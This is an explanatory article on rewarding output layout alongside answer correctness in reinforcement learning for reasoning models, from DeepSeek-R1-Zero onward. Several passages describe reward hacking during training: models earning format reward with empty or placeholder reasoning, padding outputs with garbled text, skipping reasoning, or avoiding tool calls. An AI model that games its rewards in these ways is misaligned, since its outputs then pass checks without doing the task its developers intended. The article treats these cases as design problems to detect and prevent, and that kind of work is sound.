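# Format rewards alongside correctness rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

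## What a format reward is and how DeepSeek-R1-Zero used it

A format reward is a score that a language model receives during reinforcement learning for laying out its output in a required way, such as putting its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. It depends only on the layout, so an output with the required tags earns the full format reward even if its answer is wrong. Developers usually add it to a correctness reward, which depends on whether the answer matches a known reference. This combination became well known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published an account of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and later training recipes adopted it.

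Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an ordinary program to score a model's outputs. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how they trained a family of open language models. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, instead scores outputs with a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on people's preferences between answers. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes RLVR as the de facto method wherever a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

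### The training loop

Training starts from a set of problems with known answers. The model generates several outputs for each problem, sampled at random so that they differ. A program finds the final answer in each output, compares it with the reference answer and assigns a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. It repeats this with new problems and never gives the model a worked solution.

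The correctness reward is usually simple. In *Tulu 3* it is a fixed constant for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. DeepSeek used 1 and 0 for mathematics, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its mathematics set held about 26,000 questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. DeepSeek left out proofs because a program can't easily check them. For programming problems, the check runs the model's code against test cases.

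DeepSeek's training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It judges each output against the other outputs for the same problem, and the result of that comparison is the advantage. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the formula for output *i* in a group of *G* outputs:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all *G* rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes four outputs and only one has the right answer, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct output has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong output has about −0.58. A correct output has a larger advantage when fewer of the other outputs are correct. If three of the four had been right, each correct output would have had an advantage of only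 0.58 for the same reward of 1.

GRPO raises the probability of an output with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage. The change grows with the size of the advantage, within limits. GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the output's probability under the current model to its probability under the slightly older copy that generated it. It clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1 to keep a single step from changing the model too much. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

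Two features of this procedure matter for format rewards. The first is that when every output in a group gets the same reward, those rewards produce no update, because each one equals the group's mean. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for Nature, described a model that makes 15 guesses at a problem and gets them all wrong. "There is no learning signal whatsoever," he told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The starting model therefore has to solve a problem at least sometimes before it can learn anything about that problem from the correctness reward.

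GRPO also assigns the same value to every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) in an output, as Nathan Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It therefore cannot credit the step that solved the problem without also crediting a detour before it. If an output scores above its group's average because its tags were in order, the update makes both the tags and everything between them more probable.

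### The template and the reward

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had been pretrained on text but had not yet learned to follow instructions. Because a base model continues whatever text it receives, DeepSeek put every problem into a short template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons through it before giving the answer. It states that the reasoning goes inside think tags and the answer inside answer tags, and shows the two in order with placeholder text. The question follows, and the model continues from there.

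The template specifies only this structure. DeepSeek writes that it deliberately left out any demand for reflection or for a particular problem-solving strategy because it wanted to see what the model would develop without such hints.

The reward had two parts. DeepSeek's name for the correctness reward is the accuracy reward. The format reward required the model to put its thinking between the think tags. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, lists the two without saying how they combine. The later version gives the sum, and adds that the parts enter it "with the same weight":

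$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Programs computed both the correctness reward and the format reward. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for this training because it had found that they are prone to reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The Nature supplement shows a case from the training of the later R1 model, in which the score from a helpfulness reward model climbed while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. In DeepSeek's software, an "answer matcher" and a "format checker" are separate components behind one interface, so a developer can switch one off and leave the other running. Hugging Face's open-source training library, TRL, has the same split. Its documentation lists one function that compares the answer with the reference and another that returns 1 if think tags enclose the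 reasoning and 0 if they do not.

DeepSeek's stated purpose for the format reward was to mark off the reasoning so that people could read and analyse it, not to improve the answers. This was reasonable for research on how reasoning develops, since DeepSeek went on to count words such as "wait" in the outputs and track how their frequency rose during training. Kambhampati doubts that the tagged text corresponds to the steps by which the model reaches its answer. He points out that training on outcomes rewards every token in a correct output, including tangents and dead ends. A format reward can make the reasoning easy to find, but it doesn't affect whether the text is a faithful record.

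DeepSeek also used a format reward to train DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's more polished successor. The final round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general prompts such as creative writing, editing and role-playing. The checkable problems kept the rule-based reward. For the general prompts, which have no right answer that a program can check, DeepSeek added the format reward to a score from a reward model. It judged harmlessness on the whole response, but judged helpfulness on the final summary alone to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The format reward arguably serves a more practical purpose here than in R1-Zero, because scoring the summary separately requires a reliable boundary between it and the reasoning.

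DeepSeek writes that the reward signal is "solely based on the correctness" of final predictions, with no constraints on the reasoning process. Taken literally, this contradicts the use of a format reward, because an R1-Zero output could raise its reward simply by using the tags, without any change in its answer. DeepSeek probably means that no part of the reward judges the content of the reasoning, which is true as far as the published description goes.

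It is also unclear what the format reward contributed. In the January 2025 account, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over training. This is good evidence that the training method as a whole worked, but separating the effects of the two rewards would require an ablation, a comparison run without one component. DeepSeek reports no ablation of the format reward in the paper or its supplement.

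The supplement does contain an ablation of a different stylistic reward, which shows what the missing ablation of the format reward might have looked like. R1-Zero tended to mix languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without that reward. Language consistency gradually decayed without the reward but held steady with it, while mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores dropped slightly. DeepSeek accepted this drop for the sake of readability. Its publications don't show whether the format reward improved performance, reduced it or had no effect. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which covers attempts to replicate the model, found no rigorous ablation of the format reward in that later work either.

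### The prompt, the parse requirement and the format reward

Three mechanisms push a model towards a layout, and published descriptions often conflate them. The prompt specifies the layout. Under the parse requirement, an answer the program cannot find counts as wrong. The format reward explicitly adds reward for following the layout.

A single output shows how format and correctness rewards differ. A model is given the problem 12 × 7 with a template like R1-Zero's, which specifies think tags and then answer tags. The model writes that ten sevens are 70 and two more sevens make 84, then puts 84 inside answer tags, but it never uses the think tags.

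- The prompt has no effect on the score. It made the tags more likely before the model wrote its first word, and it attaches no consequence to their absence.
- Under the parse requirement, the program searches for the answer tags, finds 84 and matches it with the reference. The correctness reward is 1. The missing think tags make no difference, because the program never looked for them.
- The format check, the program behind the format reward, looks for a pair of think tags and finds none. The format reward is 0.

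Under R1-Zero's summed reward, the output scores 1, whereas a fully tagged version would score 2. If the output also lacked answer tags and ended with the words "make 84", a strict program would find no answer to compare, and the correctness reward would fall to 0 although the arithmetic is right. A parse requirement therefore rewards layout indirectly, because the model receives the correctness reward only for right answers that the program can locate.

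Some recipes rely on that indirect pressure alone. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open reproduction of R1-Zero-style training, extracts the text between the answer tags and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, with no format reward. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar setup, with reasoning in think tags, the final prediction in a typeset box, and a single reward of 1 or 0. Its layout is meant to let a program extract and verify the answer, which is not the purpose DeepSeek gave for its format reward.

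Other recipes combine the mechanisms. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), which trains a small model to answer questions about videos, gives a format reward only if each of the four opening and closing tags appears exactly once. It also gives zero accuracy reward when a format error prevents answer extraction. A response that omits its answer tags therefore earns neither reward, so a format error can reduce the total reward by more than the format reward alone.

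The mechanisms in R1-Zero specified different layouts. The template names think tags and answer tags. DeepSeek's example of a parse requirement for mathematics is a final answer in a box, and its description of the format reward mentions only the think tags. An output could satisfy any one of these and fail the others. How much reward a badly formatted output loses also depends on how strict the answer extraction is. For instance, the answer-checking function in Hugging Face's library compares the plain text when it can't parse the mathematics.

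*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists Open-Reasoner-Zero among the projects with formatting in their reward, and cites it for the finding that the format reward reaches its maximum within about 60 steps. But *Open-Reasoner-Zero* states that its reward checks only correctness. The quantity that levelled off so early was probably the share of outputs with the right layout, which rose because correct answers without tags earned nothing. The distinction between that share and a format reward matters to someone deciding whether to reward layout separately.

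### Four possible outcomes

An output's answer and format can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The table shows the total reward for each. The format weight *w* multiplies the format reward before it is added to a correctness reward of 1.

| Outcome | Sum with format weight *w* | R1-Zero (*w* = 1) | *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (*w* = 0.1) | Parse requirement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
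| Correct, formatted | 1 + *w* | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Correct, not formatted | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong, formatted | *w* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong, not formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The R1-Zero column assumes a format reward of 1 or 0, as in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), whose recipe is modelled on DeepSeek's. The column for *w* = 0.1 comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), whose reward lists the same four cases. The last column assumes that the program can't find the answer when the layout is missing. If it can, the correct but unformatted output also gets 1 in that column.

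Designers disagree most about the two middle rows. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a correct answer in the wrong layout as a separate case, such as a response that reaches the right answer but contains several think tags instead of one pair. Labeling that response simply correct or incorrect would ignore either its layout or its answer. The paper's recipe subtracts a penalty between 0 and 1 from the reward of any badly formatted output, so a correct one keeps a smaller positive reward and a wrong one's negative reward becomes lower. This ranks the outcomes in the same order as the *w* = 0.1 column.

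Reward hacking can occur in the row for a wrong answer in the right layout, because the model is rewarded for tags that contain nothing useful. Hugging Face's documentation has samples that fit both middle rows. Its sample for the answer check is a sentence with one third in a box and no think tags, which scores 1 for correctness. Its sample for the format check has "This is my reasoning" inside think tags, followed by "This is my answer", which scores 1 for format without answering any question.

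With equal weights, as in the R1-Zero column, a correct answer without think tags and a wrong answer with them earn the same reward. Many later recipes give format a smaller weight, so the correct answer earns more. The wrong answer still earns the format reward, though, and on hard problems that may be the only reward available. When all sixteen outputs that R1-Zero sampled for a question were wrong, they had the same correctness reward, which gave GRPO no signal. If only some of them had think tags, the format reward still separated them, and the update raised the probability of the tagged outputs as a whole, including their mistaken reasoning.

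## Deciding whether to include a format reward

A designer can leave out the format reward if the correctness reward is enough to produce the layout, as it often is. When the grading program must parse the answer from a particular layout, only outputs with that layout can earn the correctness reward. The correctness reward may not be enough if the model produces a correct, parseable answer so rarely that training has almost nothing to reinforce, or if the designer wants a layout that the program ignores when it extracts the answer, such as think tags. A format reward can help with either problem, but it can also distort training, and experiments have given conflicting results about how often it is worth including.

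### Evidence for using correctness alone

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* rewarded only correctness when training Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. Even without a format reward, the share of responses in the right format rose quickly. After a tenth as many training steps, the 32B model also outscored one that DeepSeek had trained from the same Qwen base with the R1-Zero method. That comparison is weak evidence about the format reward, because the two projects also used different algorithms and data.

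The rise in compliance is more direct evidence, but this recipe made compliance easy. The prompt ended with an opening think tag, so the model never had to produce one. It also described the tags and repeated, in the user's message, that the answer had to go inside answer tags. With this prompt, even before training, the base model usually produced well-formatted responses. The developers had also filtered out problems that a language model never solved in a preliminary check. Training therefore probably began with plenty of outputs that were both parseable and correct.

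Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, give the general argument for omitting a format reward. Their model reasons in rounds and ends each one with a summary. In the next round it is given only the question and the latest summary. An attempt stops if a round lacks the required layout, so they argue in an appendix that the reward for solving the task already covers the layout. This is convincing for their system, but they had first fine-tuned the model on existing reasoning traces converted to the new layout, so it could write valid rounds before reinforcement learning started. Their results therefore show only that a correctness reward can maintain a layout the model has already learned.

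A stronger objection is that format rewards do damage. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy rose for all ten, including weak models. Across a set of mathematics benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B went from 10.6% to 22.0% and Mistral-7B from 5.3% to 18.6%. They then compared this reward with a stricter one that gave −1 to any response without the required layout, such as a final answer in a box. Under the stricter reward, Llama's responses grew rapidly longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the layout from the start but later still had lower accuracy and much shorter reasoning. They think this happens because many base models can't follow the layout at first, so the penalty punishes correct attempts.

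This experiment is good evidence against a harsh penalty but much weaker evidence against a small bonus, because the two rank outputs differently. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains one correct answer without a box, three wrong answers in boxes and four wrong answers without boxes. If the strict reward gives −1 to any output without a box, and otherwise 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the boxed wrong answers get 0 and the rest, including the correct answer, get −1. GRPO then gives the boxed wrong answers an advantage of about +1.29 and the other outputs about −0.77, which trains the model away from its only correct answer. With a correctness reward of 1 plus a format bonus of 0.1, the correct answer has an advantage of about +2.6 and all the wrong ones have negative advantages.

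*PrAg-PO* (2026) supports this reading. In its mathematics experiments, simple additive format rewards often performed best, while heavily restrictive rules could cause early collapse. This doesn't explain Qwen's late decline, however. A model that already follows the format should rarely be penalized, so something other than lost correct attempts may have been involved.

Format rewards can also discourage agents from taking actions before they answer. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting the frames it needed. At each step, the model wrote a thought in think tags and then an action in action tags, such as choosing frames from one part of the video or giving its final answer. In the run with a format reward, the number of actions fell rapidly early in training. The researchers attribute this to the format reward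 being comparable in size to the accuracy reward. The model could earn the format reward safely by guessing an answer at once, while each extra action risked a format error and a total reward of zero.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an immediate guess is right 28% of the time, and that requesting frames raises this to 40% but carries a 20% risk of a format error that forfeits all reward. With no format reward, guessing earns 0.28 on average and requesting frames earns 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32, so training favours requesting frames. With a format reward of 1, guessing earns 1.28 and requesting frames earns 0.8 × 1.40 = 1.12, so training favours guessing. The switch happens when the format reward exceeds 0.2. It could happen at a smaller format reward for an agent that needs several actions per question, because the agent has more chances to make an error.

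He et al. dropped the format reward. They could do this safely because they had already fine-tuned the model on 2,392 examples of the action syntax, and their software ended any attempt that contained a malformed action, so a format reward would have added little. Dropping it may not be safe for a base model that has never seen the syntax.

### Search and tool-use agents

Most of the ablations in which a format reward helped come from agents that call a search engine. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) has the most informative set, twelve comparisons with Qwen2.5 models. The model had to put its queries in search tags, and a query outside them never reached the search engine. The outcome-only runs gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The other runs also gave a smaller reward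 for a wrong answer in the right format and reduced the reward for a correct answer in the wrong format. The table shows average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks. "Instruct" models are versions that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

| Model size and algorithm | Base, outcome only | Base, with format reward | Instruct, outcome only | Instruct, with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
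| 3B, PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.325 | 0.334 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.370 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 14B, PPO | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.433 | 0.456 |
| 14B, GRPO | 0.462 | 0.491 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

Jin and colleagues write that the format reward consistently improves performance, particularly for base models. Their table does show larger gains for base models, but the improvement is not consistent across runs. Five of the six base runs improved, and the average change across all six was a gain of 0.04. Only three of the six instruct runs improved, and their average change was close to zero. Each setting has a single score with no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise. The gains of 0.07 or more, all from base models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, are less likely to be.

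These results count against the argument that correctness already covers any layout the task depends on, because the task depends on search tags and rewarding them separately still helped. The individual benchmarks suggest why. For the 3B base model trained with PPO, the format reward raised the score only from 0.587 to 0.607 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, but from 0.088 to 0.323 on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining several facts. A model can answer many general knowledge questions from memory, so it can earn the correctness reward without searching, and that reward does little to teach it the search format. The format reward probably kept the model searching until it met questions where searching helped it answer correctly.

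Other search agents fit this account. *R1-Searcher* (2025) found that a Llama model trained without the first stage answered directly instead of using retrieval. It also reports that its format rewards made training more stable and prevented abnormal outputs. *Search-P1* (2026) compared a soft format reward, a strict one that gave zero for any violation, and no format reward. The soft version converged significantly faster. The strict version produced almost no reward in the early steps because the model made so many formatting errors, the same difficulty Llama had under the −1 penalty.

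The same reward term kept these agents searching but made the video model stop requesting frames. This is probably because an immediate guess passed the format check in the video system, so the safest way to collect the reward was to avoid actions. A designer of a tool-using agent should therefore ask whether an output with no tool calls passes the check. If it does, the reward may discourage the tool calls it was supposed to improve.

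For some tools, getting the syntax right is a large part of the task. *MCP Bridge* (2025) trained two Qwen3 models to call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and software. Its main measure was F1, which falls when a model misses the right tools or chooses wrong ones. With only a reward for choosing the right tool, the 4B model reached an F1 of 61.3% and the 8B model reached 68.6%. With only a format reward, the 8B model reached 73.4%, about as good as with both rewards. Each figure is the best result from several training algorithms, so all of them are biased upward. Part of the format reward's gain may also come from producing calls that the test can parse, rather than from choosing better tools.

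### Layouts that correctness cannot enforce

A correctness reward has no direct effect on anything the grading program ignores, such as the missing think tags in the 12 × 7 example. How often the tags appear depends on the prompt and on incidental effects of training. DeepSeek saw a similar property, language consistency, decline when it trained without a reward for it.

*Think Twice* (2025) reports this failure in a model that judges other models' responses. The model was supposed to reason in two passes. When its developers removed the format checks, a correct verdict earned the reward however the model reached it, and the model learned to skip its reasoning and give only the verdict. The developers found that a binary correctness reward within a required format worked best. They argue that feedback without the checks is ambiguous because it doesn't distinguish bad reasoning from bad formatting.

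*SSRL* (2025) trained models to act as their own search engine, writing both the queries and the retrieved information from memory. In its ablation, a format reward improved both base and instruct models on every benchmark, and responses grew drastically longer without it. For instruct models, this is a better result than Jin and colleagues got with a real search engine. No outside software has to read the queries in SSRL, so malformed tags don't stop the search, which may explain the difference.

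Sometimes another part of the system depends on the boundary between reasoning and answer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, from Tencent, keeps a format reward with a weight of 0.5 when training Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. For open-ended prompts, it also subtracts a penalty when the answer is much longer than the thinking, because the model had been raising its score from a reward model by writing long answers after little thought. The program can measure the two lengths only if the tags are in place. DeepSeek similarly needed to separate the reasoning from the final summary when it judged R1's helpfulness on the summary alone.

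A format reward can also be worth including to help human readers. *Mental-R1* (2026) trains models for mental health assessment to reason through a fixed series of cognitive stages. Its format reward requires a tag for each stage, exactly once and in order, with text inside. A correctness reward alone would be unlikely to produce this structure, since the model can reach the right label without it. The structure may or may not improve the reasoning, but it lets people read an assessment stage by stage.

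Rewarding tags doesn't ensure that they contain useful reasoning, and recipes with a format reward increasingly try to address this. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives up to 0.75 for format, compared with 1 for accuracy, and subtracts 0.6 if the thinking is empty. This and the other 2026 examples show that developers haven't settled on whether to include a format reward. They tend to omit it when the starting model already knows the layout and keep it when they need structure that the answer check doesn't test.

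### The cold-start calculation

For a layout that the program does require, the decision depends mainly on how often the untrained model earns the correctness reward. Let *p* be the probability that an output parses, meaning that the program finds an answer in it, and let *q* be the probability that a parsed answer is correct. An output then earns the reward with probability *pq*. If the outputs in a group of *G* are independent, the chance that at least one of them earns it is:

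$$P = 1 - (1 - pq)^G$$

With *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.2 and *G* = 16, *pq* is 0.06 and *P* is about 0.63. Most groups contain a success, and each success also has the right layout, so training raises both accuracy and compliance. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.05, *pq* is 0.0005 and *P* is about 0.008. Nearly every group then has only zero rewards and produces no update. The table adds two cases and shows how many groups would contain a success in a training step with 128 problems.

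| *p* (parses) | *q* (correct if parsed) | Chance of a success in a group of 16 | Groups with a success, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 1 |

In the middle rows, raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.9 with no change in mathematical ability increases the number of useful groups from about 1 to 67. In the last row, the model's output almost always parses but its answer is almost never right, so better formatting would make hardly any difference. The correctness reward would look like the same flat line on a plot for this row and the second, so a designer should measure *p* and *q* separately.

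The same formula shows when a format reward can get learning started. GRPO can learn from a format reward only when some outputs in a group have the required layout and others don't. At *p* = 0.01, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one parseable output, or 19 groups out of 128, compared with one usable group for the correctness reward. At *p* = 0.0001, such a group appears only about once every five steps, so the format reward has a cold-start problem too. This all assumes that the format reward checks for the layout the parser needs. If the parser looks for a box but the format reward checks for think tags, compliance can reach 100% while *p* stays at 0.01.

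Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs on small budgets, writes that when *q* is the real obstacle, the format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays at 0, and the rising total looks like learning. Verma recommends gating, which rewards format only if the answer is also correct. Gating prevents a model from earning reward for format alone, but it doesn't help a model that can't yet produce a parseable answer, because that model's answers are never marked correct.

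A correctness-only run can also look worse than it is. Verma describes training a 32B model on hard competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. In roughly 70% of steps, the reward and the loss were exactly zero, and the team had drafted plans to stop the run. In steps with both right and wrong answers, the mean reward was 0.48, so the model was still getting a useful signal some of the time. Frequent zero-reward steps are therefore not enough reason to add a format reward.

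The formula assumes that *pq* is the same for every problem, but in real training sets it varies. If the model succeeds 60% of the time on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest, the average *pq* is still 0.06, but only about a tenth of the groups contain a success, not the 63% given above. Sampling real groups and counting the ones with mixed results is therefore safer than putting averages into the formula.

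### Other ways to get the layout

A designer with a low *p* can often raise it before training starts, most easily by changing the prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with DeepSeek's R1 template, with a template made for Qwen's mathematics models, and with no template. They had another model judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. Llama and the DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering every time.

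A badly matched template can greatly lower a model's benchmark scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks with no template, 26.5% with the Qwen template and 0.0% with the R1 template. A designer who tried only the R1 template might conclude that the model needed a format reward, when it could already solve a large share of the problems. Training can fix a less extreme mismatch. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 7.9% with the R1 template and 33.1% without one, but training with a correctness reward alone brought both to about 40%, as long as the R1 run used a broad enough set of questions.

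Simpler prompts can help weak models. Zeng and colleagues found that asking such models to put the answer in a box often produced irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training and made training unstable, so they asked Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models only for step-by-step reasoning. Another option is to include a worked example in the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a single example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Some of that gain may have come from stopping properly, because about 20% of the model's responses had been ending in repetition, which can prevent a final answer.

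Prefilling a tag means writing it at the end of the prompt, so that the model continues from inside it. This guarantees the opening think tag, but not the closing tag or the answer tags. It also can't make an unsuitable template work. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% with the R1 template, which already ended with an opening think tag.

A simpler layout may also remove the problem. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) tried three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Base to call a search tool in JSON, a strict data format with nested brackets and quotation marks. The model couldn't produce JSON reliably, and all three attempts failed completely. With plain tags, the same base model learned the calls from scratch and ended up ahead of the instruct models. The instruct models did better with JSON, which matched their earlier training. A designer who is free to choose should use the layout the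 model already knows.

When prompts and simpler tags aren't enough, a short round of supervised fine-tuning can teach the layout directly, by training the model to imitate correctly formatted examples. This is how the video agent and the model that reasons in rounds learned theirs. The risk is that fine-tuning narrows what the model tries during reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general instruction dataset for different lengths of time, trained each version by reinforcement learning, and recorded its best average score:

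| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after reinforcement learning (%) | 49.6 | 48.2 | 44.6 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 34.0 |

Ten steps lowered the score only slightly, perhaps no more than noise would, but 200 steps lowered it by more than ten points. With 512 examples per step, ten steps covered about 5,000 examples, twice as many as He and colleagues used to teach their syntax. The dataset was general instructions and replies, so the damage may have come from imitating that style of answer rather than from learning a format. A small set of examples with long, careful reasoning in the right layout would probably do less harm, but this experiment didn't include one.

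One advantage of a format reward over fine-tuning is that the model learns the layout from its own outputs, without imitating anyone else's reasoning. *Mental-R1* also points out that the reward becomes inactive once the model complies reliably. A mild format reward is therefore a reasonable choice for a model with a low but measurable *p*, as long as the model doesn't learn something worse in the early steps.

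### A decision procedure

The numerical thresholds below are rough judgements. No study has established them.

1. **Write down who or what needs the layout.** If only the answer-checking program needs it, the parse requirement may be enough. If a search engine, another reward or a human reader needs tags that the program ignores, go to step 6 once the model can earn the correctness reward.

2. **Sample before training.** Take about 200 training problems and generate as many outputs for each as training will use, with the real prompt and length limit. Record how many outputs parse, how many of those are correct, and how many groups contain both successes and failures.

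3. **Check for truncation.** In the first version of one of Verma's runs, every output hit the length limit before it finished. The outputs looked like failures of format or ability, but the model only needed more room. A format reward would have been the wrong fix.

4. **If at least a tenth of the groups are mixed, start with correctness alone.** Track the parse rate for the first 50 to 100 steps. In most cases it should rise without help.

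5. **If fewer are mixed, find out whether *p* or *q* is the cause.** When most outputs parse but the answers are wrong, use easier problems. Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral-7B failed on hard mathematics problems because it so rarely earned a reward, and their main run trained it on easier ones. When few outputs parse, try another template, a prefilled tag or a simpler layout, and sample again. If *p* is still low but above about 1%, add a small format reward for the element that the parser needs. Below that, fine-tune briefly on a few thousand examples or fewer, and stop as soon as the model produces the layout regularly.

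6. **For tags that the answer check ignores, do a short run without the format reward first.** If the tags stay in nearly every output, the reward is unnecessary. If they start to disappear, add it as a bonus, and avoid a penalty large enough to put a correct answer below a wrong one.

7. **For an agent, count tool calls from the first step.** If they fall soon after the format reward goes in, check whether an immediate answer with no tool calls earns the full format reward. If it does, change the check or remove the reward.

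## Writing the format check, and the empty or degenerate outputs that pass it

Rewarding format requires a program that checks for it. Training generates so many outputs that some will eventually pass the check with little or no reasoning in them. If these outputs receive the same reward as good ones, the format reward does nothing to discourage them.

### From a simple pattern to a strict check

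The simplest check is a pattern that matches an opening think tag, any text, and a closing think tag. It follows the description in *DeepSeek-R1*, which requires only that the reasoning sit between think tags. Here are six invented outputs for the earlier problem, 12 × 7.

| Output | Think block | Answer block | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper reasoning | Ten sevens are 70, two more are 14, total 84. | 84 | |
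| Empty | (nothing) | 84 | |
| Placeholder | thinking process here | 84 | |
| Misplaced reasoning | Let me work this out. | Ten sevens are 70, two more are 14, so 84. | |
| Repeated tags | Maybe 82. | 82 | A second think block ("Or 84.") and a second answer block (84) |
| Trailing text | Ten sevens are 70, two more are 14, total 84. | 84 | A long run of garbled words after the last tag |

All six pass the simple pattern, although the designer wanted only the first. The next table adds five rules from left to right, and each column also applies the rules before it.

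| Output | Simple pattern | Each tag once | Tags in order | Nothing outside the blocks | Extractable answer | Non-empty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper reasoning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Empty | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Placeholder | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Misplaced reasoning | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
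| Repeated tags | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Trailing text | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Requiring each of the four tags exactly once stops the model from making several guesses in one output. The program has to count the tags, because the "any text" part of a pattern for a think block followed by an answer block can match extra tags too. The rule also rejects good reasoning that quotes a tag, for instance when the model restates its instructions, and some sensible layouts. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to alternate between thinking and giving intermediate answers, so its check requires every tag to close and the two kinds of block to alternate, but doesn't limit the output to one of each.

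None of the six outputs breaks the order rule, which is meant to catch outputs that give the answer before the reasoning. Reasoning that comes after the answer can't have contributed to it, because the model generates text from left to right. The rule has little downside unless the designer wants an answer followed by an explanation.

Banning text outside the blocks can stop a model from padding its output after the answer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of training models with up to a trillion parameters, compares two format checks on a 104-billion-parameter model. With a check that required only the think tags, outputs grew rapidly longer while the reward stayed flat. The developers found in the raw text that the model was adding endless garbled words after its answer. A stricter check, which required both pairs of tags and an end-of-output marker straight after the last one, stopped the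 growth. In *Guided-RLVR*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tell the model in the prompt to stop after the last tag, and penalise trailing text on top of the ordinary format reward. The rule does reject a right answer followed by a harmless closing sentence. The program should at least ignore stray spaces and line breaks, as the check in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) does.

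A format check can catch reasoning misplaced in the answer block by testing whether an answer can be extracted from that block. How well this works depends on the parser. A parser that takes the last number from any text would accept the misplaced reasoning above, while one that accepts only a bare number would reject "84 apples". Using the correctness reward's parser for the format check avoids the worst mismatch, in which an output passes the check but the grader can't extract its answer. For structured answers, the rule can be more detailed. *Saliency-R1* (2025), whose model identifies the objects that stand out in an image, gives 0.5 for exactly one well-formed block of each kind and another 0.5 if the text in the answer block follows the syntax the rest of the system needs.

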